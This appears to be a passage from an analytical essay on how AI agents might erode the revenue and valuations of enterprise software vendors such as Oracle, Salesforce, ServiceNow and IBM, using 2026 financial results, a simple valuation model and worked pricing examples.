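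Oracle's customers clearly pay much more for upkeep than it costs Oracle to provide. The company generally sets the price of upkeep as a percentage of the licence fee, so a firm that never calls for help pays as much as a similar firm that calls every week. Oracle's accounts are consistent with two explanations for why a bank, for example, would pay this. The bank may think upkeep is a good deal, since an attack on an unpatched database could cost it far more. Or it may pay because moving to another database is difficult and only Oracle can supply new versions of Oracle's code.

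The size of a vendor's profit margin matters for the forecasts because, if agents made it cheap to move a database, a vendor charging many times its costs would have much more income to lose than one charging slightly above them.

Oracle's support revenue has grown by only 3 percent in nine years, well below inflation, and its licence revenue fell by 9 percent in the latest year. When Oracle (2026) announced those results in June, it attributed that spring's fall in software revenue to customers moving to the cloud. In September, Oracle (2026) reported that software revenue was still falling, down 3 percent in the quarter to August. Meanwhile, revenue from its SaaS applications grew by 11 percent over the year to $15.9 billion, so at least some of the customers leaving installed software are probably renting a replacement rather than building one.

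### Where a subscription payment goes

Because Oracle sells both installed software and SaaS, its 2017 accounts give some idea of what changes when the vendor runs the program:

| Cost, year to May 2017 | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Running and supporting SaaS products | $1.3 billion | 40% of SaaS revenue |
| Supporting installed software | $1.1 billion | 5% of support revenue |
| Sales and marketing, all products | $8.2 billion | 22% of total revenue |
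| Research and development, all products | $6.2 billion | 16% of total revenue |

Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from hosting, since customers who install software provide their own machines. Oracle's SaaS business was also young and growing fast. In the last quarter of that year, running costs were 37 percent of SaaS revenue, down from 47 percent a year earlier.

Oracle's 2026 accounts give a less useful split because they combine SaaS applications and installed software with rented computing power, which Oracle is expanding rapidly for AI companies. Running costs were 29 percent of that combined revenue, and sales and marketing was 12 percent. Research spending, which Oracle reports only for the whole company, was 15 percent of total revenue.

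Oracle spent more on selling than on research in 2017. A firm that builds its own payroll program doesn't have to pay for a sales force, so it avoids the part of a vendor's price that covers selling. The research figure is harder to interpret because it combines spending on new products with maintenance of old ones, as did the federal agency records that GAO examined.

These costs don't show why customers pay. For every $100 it charges a customer, a payroll vendor might spend $1 on the bank connection that is the customer's only reason for staying, and $15 on features that hardly anyone uses.

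### The results of autumn 2026

Salesforce reported revenue of $11.63 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 13 percent more than a year earlier. About $470 million of that revenue came from Informatica, a data-management company it had bought. *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆* (刘, 2026) puts growth without Informatica at about 9 percent. Salesforce's *FY26 Q3 Financial Results* (2025) also reported growth of about 9 percent for the same quarter of 2025, before the sell-off, so these figures show no sign of customers leaving in large numbers.

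The cash figures were worse. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment in equipment, fell by a third, from $2.2 billion to $1.5 billion. A single weak quarter may only reflect the timing of payments, but Wheatley notes that analysts had expected $1.94 billion. Salesforce also forecast revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion for the next quarter, below the $12.34 billion analysts expected.

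Salesforce's shares fell by more than 10 percent that evening, even though quarterly revenue had beaten expectations. Three days earlier, the analyst Gil Luria had said in MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) that even a modest beat should be enough to lift them.

Similarly, ServiceNow reported revenue of $4.11 billion in October, slightly above forecasts, but its shares were down 19 percent the next morning. Moadel (2026), in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*, attributes the fall mainly to the company's guidance that growth in revenue under contract for the next 12 months would slow from 21 percent to 18.5 percent. Shares in Salesforce fell 6 percent and those in Workday 5 percent the same morning on the news about ServiceNow's contracts.

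ServiceNow's finance chief, Gina Mastantuono, gave two reasons unrelated to customers leaving. Some customers had renewed early, which moved their contracts into the previous quarter. Large AI deals also needed extra deployment help, which the company temporarily records as services instead of subscriptions. If she is right, selling AI has for now increased the work customers need around the software.

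Two other companies reported on the same evening as Salesforce, with very different results. The share movements are the largest that 刘 reports for that evening:

| Company | What it sells | Quarterly revenue | Change from a year earlier | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | Data storage and analysis, mainly charged by use | $1.74 billion | Up 43% | Up more than 10% |
| Salesforce | Customer-records software, traditionally charged by seat | $11.63 billion | Up 13% | Down more than 10% |
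| C3.ai | AI software for businesses | $53 million | Down 29% | Down more than 18% |

Snowflake earns more when AI agents search and analyse the data its customers keep there. Its net revenue retention was 129 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending 29 percent more than a year before. Growth in its main product revenue had accelerated for four quarters in a row. But AI work is expensive to run, and that helped to reduce the gross margin on its products from 76 percent to 72.6 percent. (Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service.)

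C3.ai withdrew its financial forecast for the year and stopped selling its existing platform and applications separately. It has folded them into C3 Code, a tool for building AI applications. The company is betting that customers would rather build software than buy it finished, which fits predictions that AI will replace software products better than anything at Salesforce does. However, Salesforce's revenue is more than 200 times as large, so C3.ai is weak evidence about the industry.

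### How a share price can fall while sales rise

Investors value a company on the cash they expect it to produce over many years. In the simplest model, the value is

$$V = \frac{C}{r-g}$$

where *C* is the cash the company will produce in the coming year, *r* is the yearly return investors require, and *g* is the rate at which they expect the cash to grow forever. The formula adds up the cash from all future years, giving less weight to later ones, and it works only if *r* is greater than *g*.

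Suppose a vendor will generate $1 billion in cash over the coming year and investors require a 10 percent annual return. If they expect that cash to grow 5 percent a year indefinitely, the company is worth $20 billion. If they expect 3 percent, it is worth $14.3 billion, or 29 percent less, even though the coming year's cash is the same. Salesforce's shares fell about 27 percent between the start of 2026 and early December. On these assumptions, a drop in expected growth of less than two percentage points would account for the whole fall.

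In the 5 percent case, the first five years provide only about 21 percent of the company's value. A year of good results is therefore weak evidence of whether investors were right to worry.

A lower share price doesn't necessarily mean lower expected growth, either. Raising *r* from 10 to 12 percent, with growth still at 5 percent, also cuts the value by 29 percent. Investors might raise *r* because interest rates have risen or because the future of software has become harder to predict. Nobody can tell from the price alone how much of the fall comes from a belief that AI will take the company's customers.

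### IBM and COBOL

IBM's shares fell in February 2026 after Anthropic wrote about using AI to modernise COBOL programs. Many banks and government agencies still run such programs on IBM's mainframes, the large computers that handle jobs like payments and tax records. Investors could lower their estimate of IBM's growth long before any bank had moved a program.

Old COBOL code makes leaving the mainframe expensive, because few programmers know the language well and often nobody has written down all the rules that decades of changes have put into a program. An AI agent that can explain and rewrite the code would make leaving cheaper, but it would also make staying cheaper, because it could maintain the existing COBOL. A bank that did leave would still need reliable machines and a way to check that every account balance was correct after the move.

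Mainframe sales are a poor early test of which effect is larger. They tend to jump when IBM releases a new model, and a bank can take years to replace a core system. IBM's software sales are also a poor test if, as Gartner argued, customers were delaying software purchases to buy hardware. A better test would count the customers who finish moving off the mainframe and compare what they spent with the cost of earlier migrations.

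### Overreaction or delay

Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques (2026) argue in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* that investors have wrongly marked down companies including Salesforce and IBM. They put the loss in software companies' value at about $2 trillion over a year. In their view, AI models are becoming interchangeable, while the customer data that Salesforce holds is becoming more valuable because AI agents need it.

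Their best evidence is Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, which reached $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue within 18 months of its launch. That is fast growth, but the total is only about 3 percent of Salesforce's revenue. They also say that nobody would trust a language model to store a company's customer records. This is probably true, but Klarna left Salesforce without using a language model to store its records.

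Contracts could also be delaying the damage to revenue. At the end of October 2025, Salesforce had $29.4 billion of revenue under contract for the following 12 months, about 70 percent of a year's revenue at that quarter's rate. Much of the revenue it reported in 2026 therefore came from contracts signed before the February sell-off.

Multi-year contracts and price rises can hide a loss of customers. Suppose a vendor sells three-year contracts, a third of them expire each year, and 10 percent of the customers whose contracts expire leave. Revenue would fall by only 3.3 percent in the first year. If the remaining customers' contracts included a 5 percent price rise, the vendor would report revenue growth of 1.5 percent.

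Marc Benioff told analysts in December that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts "across all segments and types of contracts". Customers who expected to replace Salesforce soon would presumably not agree to longer contracts without a good discount. But a vendor that feared better alternatives in 2028 would also want its customers to sign long contracts now.

Longer contracts can also make future sales look stronger than they are. A one-year contract with four months left adds four months of revenue to the total under contract for the next 12 months. If the customer extends it by three years, it adds all 12 months, even though the customer pays no more per month. Salesforce still expects growth in this total to slow from 14 percent to about 9 percent next quarter, while analysts had expected 11 percent. Part of the slowdown will occur because Informatica will then be in the previous year's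 figures too.

The results so far are evidence against a sudden collapse, but they are compatible with a gradual loss of growth. Lower share prices make sense if investors expect only that gradual loss. Sonnenfeld and colleagues say that pessimists have moved toward a similarly mild view and now expect software companies to spend more on winning customers and to have less power over prices. Sonnenfeld and colleagues reject that view as well.

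### Fewer seats

A vendor can lose income even if every customer stays and values the support. Suppose a firm pays $100 a month for each of 200 employees who use a program, or $240,000 a year. If AI agents take over enough of the work that only 120 employees need to log in, the bill falls to $144,000, even though the firm still needs the same data, security and connections.

Vendors are trying to charge for the agents' work instead. According to 刘, Salesforce and others have introduced prices per conversation or per action. In the example, the vendor would need to earn $96,000 a year from these charges to keep its revenue unchanged.

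The vendor's profit would probably still fall, because each task can require several calls to an AI model and sometimes a person to check the result. 刘 cites a Boston Consulting Group report suggesting that software companies can accept gross margins of 50 to 60 percent on new AI products at first. The report adds that some applications relying on the best models may never reach 80 to 90 percent. If the vendor makes 85 percent on seats and 55 percent on agents' work, its gross profit falls from $204,000 to about $175,000, or 14 percent, on the same revenue. Cheaper models would reduce the vendor's costs, but competitors would have them too and could cut their prices.

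The size of the threat depends on what the vendor charges for. A payroll vendor that charges for each login could lose money when an AI agent does a clerk's work. One that charges for each employee paid would lose nothing from that change, but would earn less if its customers employed fewer people. Boston Consulting Group thinks a mix of per-seat and usage charges will suit most valuable AI applications better than charging only for results.

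Benioff calls Salesforce's seats "durable". Investors can't confirm that from total revenue, because price rises, acquisitions and new products can all make up for lost seats. They would need separate figures for the number of paid seats, the average price per seat and the income from agents. They would also need to know how costs change, since a vendor has to make the same tax update whether 200 people log in or 120.
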